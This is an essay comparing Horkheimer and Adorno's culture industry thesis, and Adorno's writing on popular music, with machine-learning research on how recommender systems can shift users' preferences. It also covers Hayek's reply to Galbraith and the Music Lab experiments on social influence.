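# Manufactured preferences: the culture industry thesis and preference shift in recommender systems

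## Two accounts of how supply shapes demand

In the 1940s the German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno gave the name "culture industry" to commercially produced mass culture, which they saw as a single system that included its audience. They argued that the film, radio and popular music industries produce the demand they claim to satisfy. Since about 2017, machine-learning researchers have described a similar-sounding effect in recommender systems. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as the videos in a feed or the next song. Engineers usually train it to raise some measure of use, and it can sometimes do this more effectively by changing users' preferences than by meeting their existing ones.

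The culture industry thesis noticeably resembles research on preference shift in recommender systems, but the resemblance is hard to assess. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote about studios and broadcasters that sent everyone the same product, while the researchers write about software that sends each person something different and records what the person does with it. A rival view holds that audiences already have their own wants and that suppliers mostly have to find out what they are. Whether the older thesis anticipated the newer problem depends on exactly what each side claims, and explaining those claims requires some history and a little arithmetic.

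### Exile and one-way media

Horkheimer (1895–1973) became director of the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930. The institute had grown out of a Marxist study group, and the Gestapo seized its building in 1933, shortly after Hitler became chancellor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he went first to Geneva, then in 1934 to New York, where Columbia University took the institute in, and in 1941 to the Los Angeles area. Adorno (1903–1969) had studied philosophy in Frankfurt and composition with Alban Berg in Vienna. He had taught for two years when the Nazis expelled him from the university. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, he spent his exile in Oxford, New York and southern California. Both men therefore spent much of the war in the region where the American film industry was based.

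Horkheimer and Adorno's chapter on the culture industry is part of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), a book about how enlightened reason, which promised to free people, had become a means of dominating them. Their institute circulated 500 mimeographed copies of the book in 1944, and Querido, a publisher of German exile literature, printed a revised text in Amsterdam in 1947. In the preface, they warned that the section on the culture industry was more fragmentary than the others. In a 1966 preface, they added that they had worked from American social phenomena of the 1930s and 1940s. A fair reading treats the chapter as a fragment about a particular media system.

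In that system, a few studios and networks chose for millions of people and heard little back. Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, illustrated this by contrasting the telephone, which lets a subscriber answer, with radio, which turns everyone into a listener to the same programmes: "No machinery of rejoinder has been devised." The producers did have some information about their public. Research organisations sorted consumers by income group into red, green and blue areas on a chart, and talent scouts and studio competitions brought a few members of the audience into the industry. But the charts described groups and could not show what an individual listener did when a particular song came on. Adorno and Horkheimer called the demand that such a system meets "retroactive need", a want that the product creates and that its makers then cite as their reason for making it.

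### How a recommender works

The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines a recommender system broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to its users or decide the order in which they see it, including in search results. Most such systems have a pool of items and a history of what each user has clicked, watched or skipped. A model uses this history to predict how the user would respond to each candidate item. The system ranks the candidates by these predictions and shows the top of the list. It then adds the user's response, even if the user only scrolls past, to the history and to the data on which engineers train the next version of the model.

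X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, and the notes in xAI's *x algorithm* describe a system that closely follows this outline. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. A model predicts the probability of each of several kinds of engagement with a post, and a weighted combination of those probabilities gives the score used to order the feed. The trade outlet PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* that the engineers had removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb. The ranking now depends largely on what the model has learned from people's likes, replies and shares.

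Because users' responses become training data, the system helps produce the data it learns from. A user who never sees a gardening video leaves no record of liking one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general effect auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), meaning a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs.

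The data record engagement (measured use such as clicks, viewing time, likes or return visits) but not preference (what a person would choose or value among options). Someone may watch a clip to the end because they love the subject, or because they are bored and the other options are worse. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) includes this distinction in its model. It represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x_t$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^T x_t$, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The system observes which item the user picked but never observes $u_t$, so it has to infer $u_t$ from the picks using an assumption about how people choose.

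### Reward, policy and horizon

Suppose a video feed shows one user clips on two topics, gardening and football. The user currently watches three minutes of a gardening clip and two minutes of a football clip. The number of minutes watched is the reward, which is the quantity the designers built the system to increase. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next clip, given what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward.

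After five football clips, however, this user will have learned the players' names and begun to care who wins, and will watch six minutes of every football clip from then on. A myopic policy, trained only for the immediate response, compares three minutes of gardening with two of football and shows gardening every time. A long-horizon policy, trained for the total over many steps, compares the sums. Gardening still wins over six clips, by 18 minutes to 16, but football wins over seven, by 22 to 21, and over ten, by 40 to 30. With a horizon of seven or more clips, the policy therefore shows five football clips that the user watches for less time, because they turn the user into a football fan who watches more later, even though no engineer specified that goal.

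Designers often set the horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a reward once for every step it lies in the future. At $\gamma=0$ the system is fully myopic. With an endless supply of clips, the total discounted reward is $3/(1-\gamma)$ for gardening and $(2+4\gamma^5)/(1-\gamma)$ for football, so the system favors football when $\gamma$ exceeds roughly 0.76. Since the user and the clips are the same at every value of $\gamma$, which of the two topics this person ends up caring about depends only on $\gamma$.

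Industry has been moving toward the longer horizon. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders by reinforcement learning, is one of several recent attempts to maximise cumulative reward, on the grounds that models built to win the next click miss what happens over a session. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define the ideal objective as a discounted sum in which each recommendation earns 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period, and 0 if not. They do not optimise it directly, because return visits are rare, late and hard to credit to any one recommendation, and because reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data and must choose among an enormous number of items. Their production system relies on earlier signals that correlate with later return,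 such as saving an image or following a chain of related ones. Commercial systems thus often approximate the long-term objective using short-term behaviour that predicts it.

A recommender system can benefit from planning ahead without changing anyone's preferences. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, give an example with fixed tastes. Half the users like items from category A with probability 0.95 and items from B with probability 0.79. For the other half, the figures are 0.10 and 0.81. The system cannot tell the two groups apart, and a user leaves for good after the first item he or she dislikes. The myopic policy always offers B, which pleases 80 percent of newcomers, and collects an average of 4.01 likes per user. The best policy always offers A and collects 9.55, because it keeps the first group for a long time,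 although it loses nearly all of the second group at once.

### Four things "it changes what people want" can mean

The weakest reading is that the system changes exposure. If the feed shows more football, the user sees more football. This is true of every recommender and every newspaper editor, and we can't infer anything from it about what the user wants.

A stronger reading is that the user's behaviour changes, so that they watch more football or open the app more often. Companies measure this constantly. In their search for early signals, Wang and colleagues took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks and found that about 4 percent were active on at least three days a week for the next two. The figures don't show why these people became more active. They may have come to want something new, or they may have had a kitchen to redecorate and found the service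 useful for that.

Preference shift is a change in what a person would choose or value, given the same options. The football viewer's preferences have shifted, because this person used to pick gardening when offered both topics side by side and now picks football. Totals for a whole platform are a poor guide to preference shift, as the example from Keinan and Ben-Porat shows. Under the policy that always offers A, 52.5 percent of users like the first item, and about 87 percent of those who remain like the second. On a dashboard, this would look like users quickly acquiring a taste for A, but the increase comes entirely from the departure of users who disliked it. Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction statistically, between a change in who the users are and a change in how a given user responds.

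The most serious charge is that a system changes preferences because it gains by doing so. The later gain explains the long-horizon policy's choice of football, since the policy would have gone back to showing gardening if watch time on the football clips had never risen above two minutes. A myopic feed whose user watches four minutes of football from the start will also show football and may well produce a fan, but the user's future watch time plays no part in its decision. Carroll and colleagues accept that myopic systems can influence people in systematically undesirable ways, but a long horizon adds an incentive to change preferences.

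*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. A man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points when it first tries to draw him in. Once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at plus 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total always draws him in. Researchers use the term "user tampering" for a system's learned practice of changing a user's preferences to increase later engagement. But a system may not act on an incentive to do this. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that the behaviour would raise the score, from one that a learner pursues. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little data or the task is too hard. To establish that a real recommender tampers with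 its users, a critic has to show both that changing their preferences raises its score and that the system changes them for that reason.

### Four tests for anticipation

Almost everyone who has complained about advertising has said that business teaches people to want things, so that claim alone isn't enough for a text to count as anticipating the machine-learning problem. A text from 1944 should also contain the parts of the argument, though in ordinary prose and without technical concepts such as discount factors. Four questions identify those parts.

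1. Do Horkheimer and Adorno name the loop from supply to demand and back?
2. Do they say what the supplier gains from the change?
3. Do they give a baseline?
4. Do they say what would count against the thesis?

In the loop, what the supplier offers changes what people want, and those changed wants then guide what the supplier offers next. A claim that broadcasts influence listeners covers only the first effect. The second question is whether the supplier gains from the change itself, beyond the ordinary profit on a ticket or an advertisement. Unless the thesis gives a reason why the changed audience is worth more to the supplier than the original one, it may describe a preference shift, but not one that the supplier profits by causing.

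A baseline is the set of preferences a person would have had without the influence in question. Saying "the feed made her a football fan" requires an estimate of what she would have liked if she had not seen that feed. Carroll and colleagues propose approximating the baseline by how preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random.

The football story is easy to test. A researcher could give some users the football-heavy feed and others a random one, wait, and then offer both groups the same choice of clips. If the two groups choose alike, the story is wrong about those users. A thesis about a whole culture can hardly be tested this way, since there may be no second group to compare. Its proponents can still name something audiences or producers might do that would be evidence against it.

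## Horkheimer and Adorno: the industry produces the demand it satisfies

Horkheimer and Adorno accept that audiences in the 1940s approved of what film and radio companies gave them, but deny that this approval justified the products. The companies defended the sameness of their products by saying that millions of people in thousands of places wanted the same things, so a few production centres had to plan and standardise the supply. They also claimed that the standards came from the public's needs, which was why the public accepted them with so little resistance.

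1. Producers say that their standards came from consumers' needs, and they cite the public's approval as proof.
2. Earlier products of the same industry formed the needs that consumers now express.
3. The industry stifled other needs, which might have told against it, before they could turn into demand.
4. Approval that a practice has itself produced cannot justify the practice.
5. Therefore the public's approval is, in John Cumming's 1972 translation, "a part of the system and not an excuse for it".

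Horkheimer and Adorno leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The fourth premise is about justification, while the second and third are about causes, and as it stands it is too strong. A school that teaches children to enjoy reading helps produce the demand for its own library, but the children's pleasure in the books is still a good reason to keep the library open. To exempt the school, the argument needs a distinction between educating a taste and manufacturing one, and Horkheimer and Adorno look for it in how the industry forms its audience.

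Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a studio can't cite its ticket sales as evidence that it serves the public well. Horkheimer and Adorno argue separately, on aesthetic grounds, that the films are bad.

### Two translations

Cumming's version of the best-known sentence begins "The result is the circle of manipulation and retroactive need", which suggests that the standards really did start with consumers and that the circle developed later. Edmund Jephcott's 2002 translation presents the circle as what is actually happening, contrary to the producers' account. Jephcott's reading suits the passage better, because the sentence before it reports a claim that Horkheimer and Adorno plainly distrust.

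The translators also differ on how the industry defers to public taste. In Cumming's version, the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired", while in Jephcott's it "bows to the vote it has itself rigged". Only Cumming's wording describes a preference shift, because inspiring a vote changes what the voters want, whereas rigging it falsifies the count. The surrounding passage supports Cumming's wording, since it describes consumers who sincerely insist on Mickey Rooney over Greta Garbo and on Donald Duck over Betty Boop.

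Adorno and Horkheimer state the second premise most bluntly when they write that, as the industry's position grows stronger, it can deal more summarily with consumers' needs, "producing them, controlling them, disciplining them". The passage is in a long stretch of the chapter that is missing from the Marxists Internet Archive text, the version many readers know.

### From habit to demand

Horkheimer and Adorno argue that a film creates a need for more films like it partly by training its viewers. A regular filmgoer knows from the opening scenes who will end up rewarded, punished or forgotten. Someone who has heard enough light music can guess after a few notes how a hit song will continue, and feels flattered when the guess is right. They add that sound films move too fast for reflection. Viewers need a quick eye and some experience to follow one at all, and they miss something if they stop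 to think. Earlier films "have taught them what to expect", so they respond automatically.

Horkheimer and Adorno say that this account needs no special psychology, because the effect comes from how the products are built. They don't explain how habit becomes demand, but the step is easy to infer. A person who has learned to follow one kind of film finds it less tiring than any other kind and will tend to choose it after a day's work. This is the most believable part of the thesis, but it applies equally to other things people learn to follow, such as cricket.

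Horkheimer and Adorno adapt a second mechanism from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant asked how a general concept applies to particular sensations. The eye supplies patches of brown and some movement, and the mind needs a rule for combining them into the figure of a dog. Kant called such a rule a schema and thought that the mind applied it by a hidden art. According to Horkheimer and Adorno, the industry now applies the schemas, and its main service to the customer is "to do his schematizing for him". The spoilt heiress, her rough suitor and the hero's brief disgrace are ready-made parts, so the audience already knows where each belongs and doesn't have to classify them.

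This is a loose application of Kant. Kant's schemata are the same in every human mind and make experience possible, whereas a studio's genres are recent and local, and anyone can learn others. The analogy is therefore not evidence that the industry has captured anyone's mind, but it identifies a kind of influence that the model of Carroll and colleagues leaves out. In that model, a preference shift changes the weight a person gives to each feature on an item's list, whereas the claim about schematism concerns which features are on the list. A listener who divides all dance music into "swing" and "sweet" may have a sincere and stable preference between them, even if a record company chose those categories.

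The industry also sorts the audience. Adorno and Horkheimer hold that the distinction between A and B films, or between stories in cheap and expensive magazines, has less to do with subject matter than with classifying consumers. "Something is provided for all so that none may escape", and each person then picks, as if spontaneously, the category made for people of his type. They compare these distinctions to the difference between Chrysler and General Motors cars, which they consider basically illusory and useful for keeping up an appearance of competition.

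The research charts with their coloured income groups are part of this mechanism, because publishers who follow a chart might produce the sales that confirm it. If they offer poorer readers cheap romances and little else, those readers will buy them, and next year's chart will show that poorer readers like romances. But the sales show only that the offer shaped behaviour, since the same readers might drop the romances as soon as something else reached the newsstand at the same price.

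The suppression of needs that might resist involves two mechanisms, and the evidence for them differs greatly. One concerns supply. Adorno and Horkheimer observe that film-makers distrust any script that isn't backed by a bestseller and avoid the untried as a risk. A taste for something untried therefore never shows up at the box office. One could check this against the scripts that studios bought and refused.

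The other mechanism is control of the individual consciousness. In Cumming's translation, this control has "already" suppressed the need that might resist, while Jephcott uses the present tense, which suggests that the repression is continuous. In both versions, the industry shows customers only needs that it can satisfy and never lets them suspect that resistance is possible. Adorno and Horkheimer add that when the public does occasionally rebel, it can manage only the feeble resistance that the industry has taught it. They also write that the industry forgives the director Orson Welles's offences against convention because it regards them as calculated exceptions that confirm the system. With these additions, both contented and discontented audiences support the thesis, and it becomes hard to say what film or audience response would count against it.

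Horkheimer and Adorno do not think that the industry simply dictates to the public. "Demand has not yet been replaced by simple obedience", they write, and they recall that the film business reorganised itself shortly before the First World War by deliberately accepting the public's needs as the box office recorded them. They attribute the industry's power to its identification with a need that it has manufactured. The thesis therefore describes a loop between supply and demand, in which products form wants, ticket sales register those wants, and the sales guide the next products.

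The box-office example still poses a problem for the second premise. In 1914, the film business was barely twenty years old, so earlier films can't have formed most of the needs that customers brought to the cinema.

### How a song becomes a hit

Adorno had already dealt with this problem of the first round in his work on music. During his American exile he joined the Radio Project, a research group that studied listeners. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* recounts that one of his main disagreements with the group was over listeners' supposedly spontaneous reactions, which he thought had been shaped in advance. If he was right, a survey of what listeners like measures the effect of past broadcasts as well as any tastes the listeners already had.

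Adorno's *On Popular Music* (1941), written with the assistance of the sociologist George Simpson, gives the fullest account of how this shaping works, starting with standardisation. The chorus of a hit is thirty-two bars long, its melody stays within an octave and one note, and its subject is one of a few types, such as the home song or the lament for a lost girl. Each part begins and ends on the expected harmonies, so whatever happens in between, the listener returns to something familiar.

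Adorno says that hits need not be simple. He finds the wide melodic leaps of "Deep Purple" harder to follow than most of Haydn's melodies. He objects instead that the parts of a hit are interchangeable. The opening of one chorus could replace the opening of countless others without damage, whereas a theme in the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony gets its character from what surrounds it and would be insignificant alone.

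Car makers standardise to save money, but songwriting was still a handicraft in 1941, and Adorno points out that a tune that broke the pattern would have cost no more to write. He explains the standardisation of songs historically. Songs once competed freely, hundreds of imitations followed each success, and the most successful patterns gradually became standards. Large firms then took over these standards, enforced them and shut out songs that did not comply. The patterns drew on music that listeners had known since childhood, such as nursery rhymes, Sunday school hymns and tunes whistled on the way home. Adorno concedes that production may have institutionalised demands that originally came from the public, which is very close to the history implied by Cumming's translation of the "retroactive need" sentence.

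Standardisation would put listeners off if they noticed it, so it needs a disguise. Adorno calls this disguise pseudo-individualisation, which gives mass-produced culture the appearance of free choice. A jazz soloist seems to improvise, but the harmonic scheme leaves so little room that a "break", a short solo passage, is usually an ordinary closing formula with decorations. Labels also help to hide the sameness. The trade separates swing from sweet and Benny Goodman's band from Guy Lombardo's, and listeners come to feel that they must take sides, as if filling in a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the later chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer extend the idea to people, comparing the individuality of a film star whose hair curls over one eye to that of Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre.

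Pseudo-individualisation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry creates its audience's wants from scratch. If Adorno is right that open standardisation would provoke resistance, then listeners already want something individual, and the industry has to work to appear to provide it.

The third element is plugging, which in the music trade meant playing a song over and over to make it successful. Adorno widens the term to cover the promotion of bands, personalities and whole styles. A song worth plugging has to be like all the other current hits, so that people can take it in without effort, but it also needs one feature that sets it apart. He claims that any song that meets both conditions can succeed if publishers, well-known bands, radio and film studios cooperate enough.

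Adorno uses the example of "Night and Day", Cole Porter's song of 1932. At first the listener has only a vague sense of having heard it somewhere, which comes easily when every tune resembles the rest. Then, usually after the first full phrase of the chorus, the listener suddenly recognizes it. The listener recalls the title and is aware that a great many other people know the song too. The listener then feels a small pride of ownership, since a person who can name a tune can also hum it, cut it short or play with it at will. Finally, the listener credits this pleasure to the song and concludes that "Night and Day" is a good one. Adorno warns that these five components are interwoven in practice and doubts that they occur in sequence.

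A publisher picks a song that resembles the current hits, and bands and radio stations play it until people recognise it. People come to like the song because they recognise it, so they buy and request it. The publisher completes the circle by citing the sales as proof of what the public wants and looking for similar songs, which listeners will now recognise a little more readily. The need is fully retroactive because the plugging created it and the publisher then gives it as the reason for having published the song.

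"Night and Day" is a slightly poor example, as its chorus has 48 bars. Horkheimer and Adorno could reply with their claim that a hit song can depart from the standard length more easily than it can include even the faintest melodic or harmonic detail from outside the idiom. They may well be right, but this reply replaces a standard that anybody can check by counting bars with one that only a trained ear can judge.

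Sales figures alone cannot establish that plugging made a song popular. Suppose listeners are evenly divided between two new songs, radio stations plug the first for a month, and 70 percent then prefer it. Perhaps repetition won them over, or perhaps the first song was better and people needed a few hearings to find out. Stations in a second city could test this by plugging the second song. If 70 percent there came to prefer the second song, plugging would explain the shift, whereas if 70 percent still preferred the first, the song itself would. Adorno's claim implies the first result, at least for songs that meet his minimum requirements. He ran no such trial, and he relied on a study by Duncan MacDougald to describe how plugging worked in practice. He would also have had to say in advance how much cooperation among publishers, bands and stations is enough, since otherwise every flop could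 be attributed to too little backing.

Two of Adorno's own observations suggest that repetition does not work through familiarity alone. Repetition works only with authority behind it, because people who happily put up with a song on the radio will not stand for someone who keeps playing it on the piano. Announcers also present a new song as the latest smash hit, and listeners take hearing it often as a sign that others like it. Adorno compares this to a soap that its advertisers call famous, whose fame consists of the advertisements. Unlike familiarity, a false report of popularity could help a song on the very first hearing.

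Adorno also observes that plugging loses its effect over time. A song has to attract attention to sell, but once people know it too well they may stop accepting it, so the industry must keep replacing its hits. Adorno calls this problem insoluble. The industry therefore has to work around listeners' boredom, which limits how far repetition can shape demand.

### What the industry gains, and where the first demand came from

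Adorno argues that the less the public discriminates, the more easily the industry can sell it cultural goods of any kind. A publisher therefore gains from making listeners less discriminating, in addition to the profit it makes on any one song.

A publisher who pays to accustom listeners to standard songs also makes them readier to accept standard songs from rival publishers, who have paid nothing. Where many small firms compete, each would therefore have reason to leave the training to others. The argument that the industry produces its own demand works much better for a few large firms that act together, which is one reason economic concentration matters so much to Horkheimer and Adorno.

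Adorno also accepts part of the producers' defence, admitting that the industry can mould people only because they "want this stuff". He traces this desire to their work. Someone who has spent the day on an assembly line or at an office machine is bored and longs for novelty, but is too tired to make the effort that real novelty requires. A standard song with a small surprise suits this state exactly. And so, he writes, "The people clamor for what they are going to get anyhow." Adorno and Horkheimer take up the idea in the 1944 chapter, where they describe amusement as the prolongation of work.

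This solves the problem of the first round but somewhat weakens the thesis. If factory work gives people a taste for undemanding songs, the song publisher may be satisfying a demand that somebody else produced, and the claim that the industry produces the demand it satisfies would be only half true. Horkheimer and Adorno can avoid this result by treating factory and studio as parts of one system, as they usually do. But work and plugging lead to different predictions. If work matters most, people with varied and interesting jobs should care less for standard hits than other people who hear the same radio programmes, whereas if plugging matters most, their jobs should make little difference.

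### What Adorno later changed

In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963), Adorno explains that he and Horkheimer replaced "mass culture" in their drafts with "culture industry" because the earlier term suggested a culture that arises spontaneously from the masses. He repeats that the customer is the industry's object, not its king.

Adorno is more guarded about the word "industry", which he says readers should not take too literally. It refers to the standardisation of the product, as in the Western, and to rationalised distribution, but not strictly to how people make the product. He had taken a similar position in 1941, when he called songwriting a handicraft, but he and Horkheimer later described the production of hit songs as more or less factory-like.

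In the 1944 chapter, the industry produces needs. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno has it "duplicate, reinforce and strengthen" a mentality that it presumes to be fixed, and he says that it could hardly exist without adapting to the masses. Reinforcement is a weaker claim than production. An industry that produced new wants would change what people want, while one that reinforced existing wants might only prevent changes that would otherwise have happened. In that case, surveys taken before and after would find no difference.

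Adorno also says more about consumers who are not taken in. He thinks they half doubt what they enjoy and want the deception even though they see through it, because life would be unbearable without these thin satisfactions. He and Horkheimer had already ended their chapter with similar consumers, who feel compelled to buy products they see through. This attitude weakens the link between behaviour and preference, because buying a ticket in this spirit does not show that a person values the film. It also raises the possibility that audiences keep some independence, an idea Adorno took further in his late essay "Free Time".

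In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno concedes that research has not conclusively proved that particular products have regressive effects. He thinks a sufficiently imaginative experiment could produce stronger evidence, which powerful financial interests would not welcome. Meanwhile, he considers it safe to assume that "steady drops hollow the stone", meaning that repeated exposure has a cumulative effect.

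If, as the proverb suggests, the harm comes from thousands of similar products over many years, a test of one film on one afternoon will probably miss it. But in using the proverb, Adorno assumes what is in dispute, that each product does a little harm. He also acknowledges that most people have not come to accept the world as the industry presents it, and he explains this by their deep unconscious mistrust. He has no independent evidence of this mistrust and infers it from the absence of the expected effect.

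In the preface to the 1969 edition, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that they no longer stood by everything in the book. But they left the text almost unchanged, and maintained that the development towards total integration had been interrupted but had not ended.

### Causes and judgements of worth

Some readers think it is a mistake to look for testable claims here. J. M. Bernstein, who edited the English collection that contains the 1963 essay, warns that Adorno was asking whether the culture industry helped or hindered the transformation of society, not attempting an objective sociology of it. Bernstein adds that the fragmentary style of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* builds up a picture from several perspectives, each something of a caricature, with no pretence of empirical accuracy.

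This warning about the tone is fair, but not every sentence is a figure of speech. The claims that any minimally suitable song can become a hit with enough backing and that recognition leads to liking are each either true or false. A researcher could test both by varying how often people hear a song and what they are told about its popularity. The claim about sorting could be tested in a similar way, by having a publisher offer readers of one type the magazines designed for another at the same price. The supply side of the third premise predicts that some of the unusual work that studios refuse would find an audience if it were offered on equal terms.

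To test the claim that earlier films train viewers to like formula films, a researcher would have to assign films to viewers at random. Regular filmgoers may like formula films because they have seen so many, or they may have seen so many because they already liked them, and comparing them with occasional filmgoers would not show which explanation is right.

Even if all these trials supported Adorno, they would establish only part of the second premise. Their subjects would have grown up with radio and film, so the trials could show that further exposure changes what such people want, but not how much a lifetime of exposure had already changed it. Measuring that would require knowing what they would have wanted otherwise. No trial can test the claim that the industry suppresses resistant needs in people's minds until the claim's defenders name a kind of resistance that the industry could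 not have taught.

Other claims are judgements of worth, which no experimental result could refute. Horkheimer and Adorno call the products rubbish and the pleasure in them a deception, and they think a person who no longer classifies for himself has been robbed. The fourth premise, that produced approval cannot serve as a justification, is also a judgement of worth, as is the distinction it requires between educated and manufactured tastes.

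Adorno's best attempt at this distinction comes from music. He admits that recognition matters in serious music too, since nobody could follow a Beethoven sonata without recognising its keys, chords and patterns. But he argues that Beethoven's listener uses the familiar to grasp something new, while the listener to a hit song only recognises the familiar. Part of this claim can be tested. A researcher could swap a few bars between two hits, and between two sonatas, and see which changes listeners notice. The experiment might show that sonatas require more of listeners, but it could not show that a person who listens for the whole is better off than one who dances to the beat.

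## The opposing view: audiences bring their own wants

The premise that approval cannot justify the practice that produced it closely resembles an argument by the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that many unmet wants in rich countries are not urgent, because the process of satisfying them also creates them. He called this the "dependence effect" and concluded that such countries needed more public services rather than more commodities.

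In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek agreed with Galbraith that people learn most of their wants from others, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would be nearly worthless. Schools set out to give pupils a taste for poetry, and Hayek asked whether this too is reprehensible.

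Like the school library, these examples require a distinction between educating a taste and manufacturing one, but they also suggest how to draw it. Poetry lessons add a pleasure to a pupil's life, whereas a firm that makes people ashamed of their skin and then sells them a cream at best returns them to where they started, with less money. Adorno's example of the suntan, in his late lecture "Free Time", is of the second kind. He says that lying in the blazing sun is not at all enjoyable, but employees who come back pale can expect colleagues to ask whether they have been on holiday. Hayek would answer that people who spend unwisely to keep up appearances may still have important needs that more production could meet, which is true but doesn't show that the tan was worth having.

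Hayek also argues that producers do not control what people want. Each producer tries to make consumers want its goods, but its competitors do the same, and these uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the surroundings in which tastes form. Consumers still choose among the offers. Hayek accepts that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine wants, so the disagreement is partly about whether they can.

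Competition limits some kinds of influence more than others. Two publishers who plug rival songs compete over which one a listener buys, but even without an agreement, both accustom the listener to thirty-two-bar choruses, and neither has a reason to promote string quartets. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against the claim that enough backing can make almost any song a hit, at least while rivals spend as much, but it gives little reason to doubt that the industry as a whole narrows what people learn to like.

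In "Free Time", Adorno accepts that business does not create wants from nothing. The camping industry, he says, could not have sold all its tents if people had not already longed to get away from home and convention. Business then extends and reproduces this longing, so that "what they want is forced upon them once again". This answers Hayek's objection but changes Adorno's complaint. Since he accepts that nobody manufactured the original longing, he cannot base his criticism on where it came from. He has to argue that camping is a poor substitute for freedom, and for that he needs an account of what freedom would be like.

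### False hits

Hayek thought that people learn more from one another than from sellers. He wrote that even when a single producer puts pressure on a consumer, the much more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset the harm. But if a false report of popularity can start a fashion, the example of other consumers will spread the producer's influence instead of offsetting the harm.

In 1940 Gerhart Wiebe studied how radio plugging affected students' opinions of popular songs. A later review of research on repetition cited him in connection with advertisers' warnings against overexposure. Music publishers had reason to heed such warnings. By 1941 listeners heard a hit three to six times a day, up from fewer than three times a week, and publishers expected it to fade after three to five months instead of a year or two. But researchers can't separate the effect of plugging from a song's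 appeal by looking only at songs already on the air.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this problem by starting the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the others at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts.

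They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a randomly ordered grid. The second time, visitors who saw the download counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. But the songs' own appeal limited these effects, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

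In a follow-up published in 2008, with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds, so the most popular song appeared last, with the download count of the least popular one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

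Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed both studies in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and put more weight on the recovery. The inversion had given the worse song a false lead in 20 of 24 pairs, and all of those leads shrank in both worlds. Among the second half of visitors, the song ranked first before the inversion beat the song ranked last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

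The 2006 data look similar. In the grid version, the rank correlation between a world's chart and the independent chart, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.57 to 0.69 for the first half of the downloads and 0.73 to 0.81 for the second. Samples of independent visitors reached only 0.79 in the second half, so little of the distortion was left. Charts in the sorted-list version recovered less fully, with second-half correlations of 0.46 to 0.74 against a benchmark of 0.75. In one of the eight sorted-list worlds, the correlation fell from the first half to the second.

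In Van de Rijt's explanation, the recovery depends on how strongly people respond to a crowd. Suppose that only 15 percent of listeners would choose song A over song B unprompted, but 95 percent of the first group choose A. If newcomers settle halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, 55 percent of the second group choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share falls to 75 percent, so only 45 percent of the third group choose it, and A eventually loses its lead. The less preferred song can keep a lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did.

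To see where the process ends, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. They chose between two options in each of seven pairs, which included song fragments, wallpapers, election candidates and environmental ideas. The less-liked option in each pair began with about 93 percent of the displayed votes, all of them fake. The better-liked option overtook it in all seven pairs.

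In another version of the experiment, each participant could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked, so an unpopular option often did not appear. The less-liked option won a lasting majority in two of the seven pairs, the election and the environmental ideas, but not in music, wallpaper or art.

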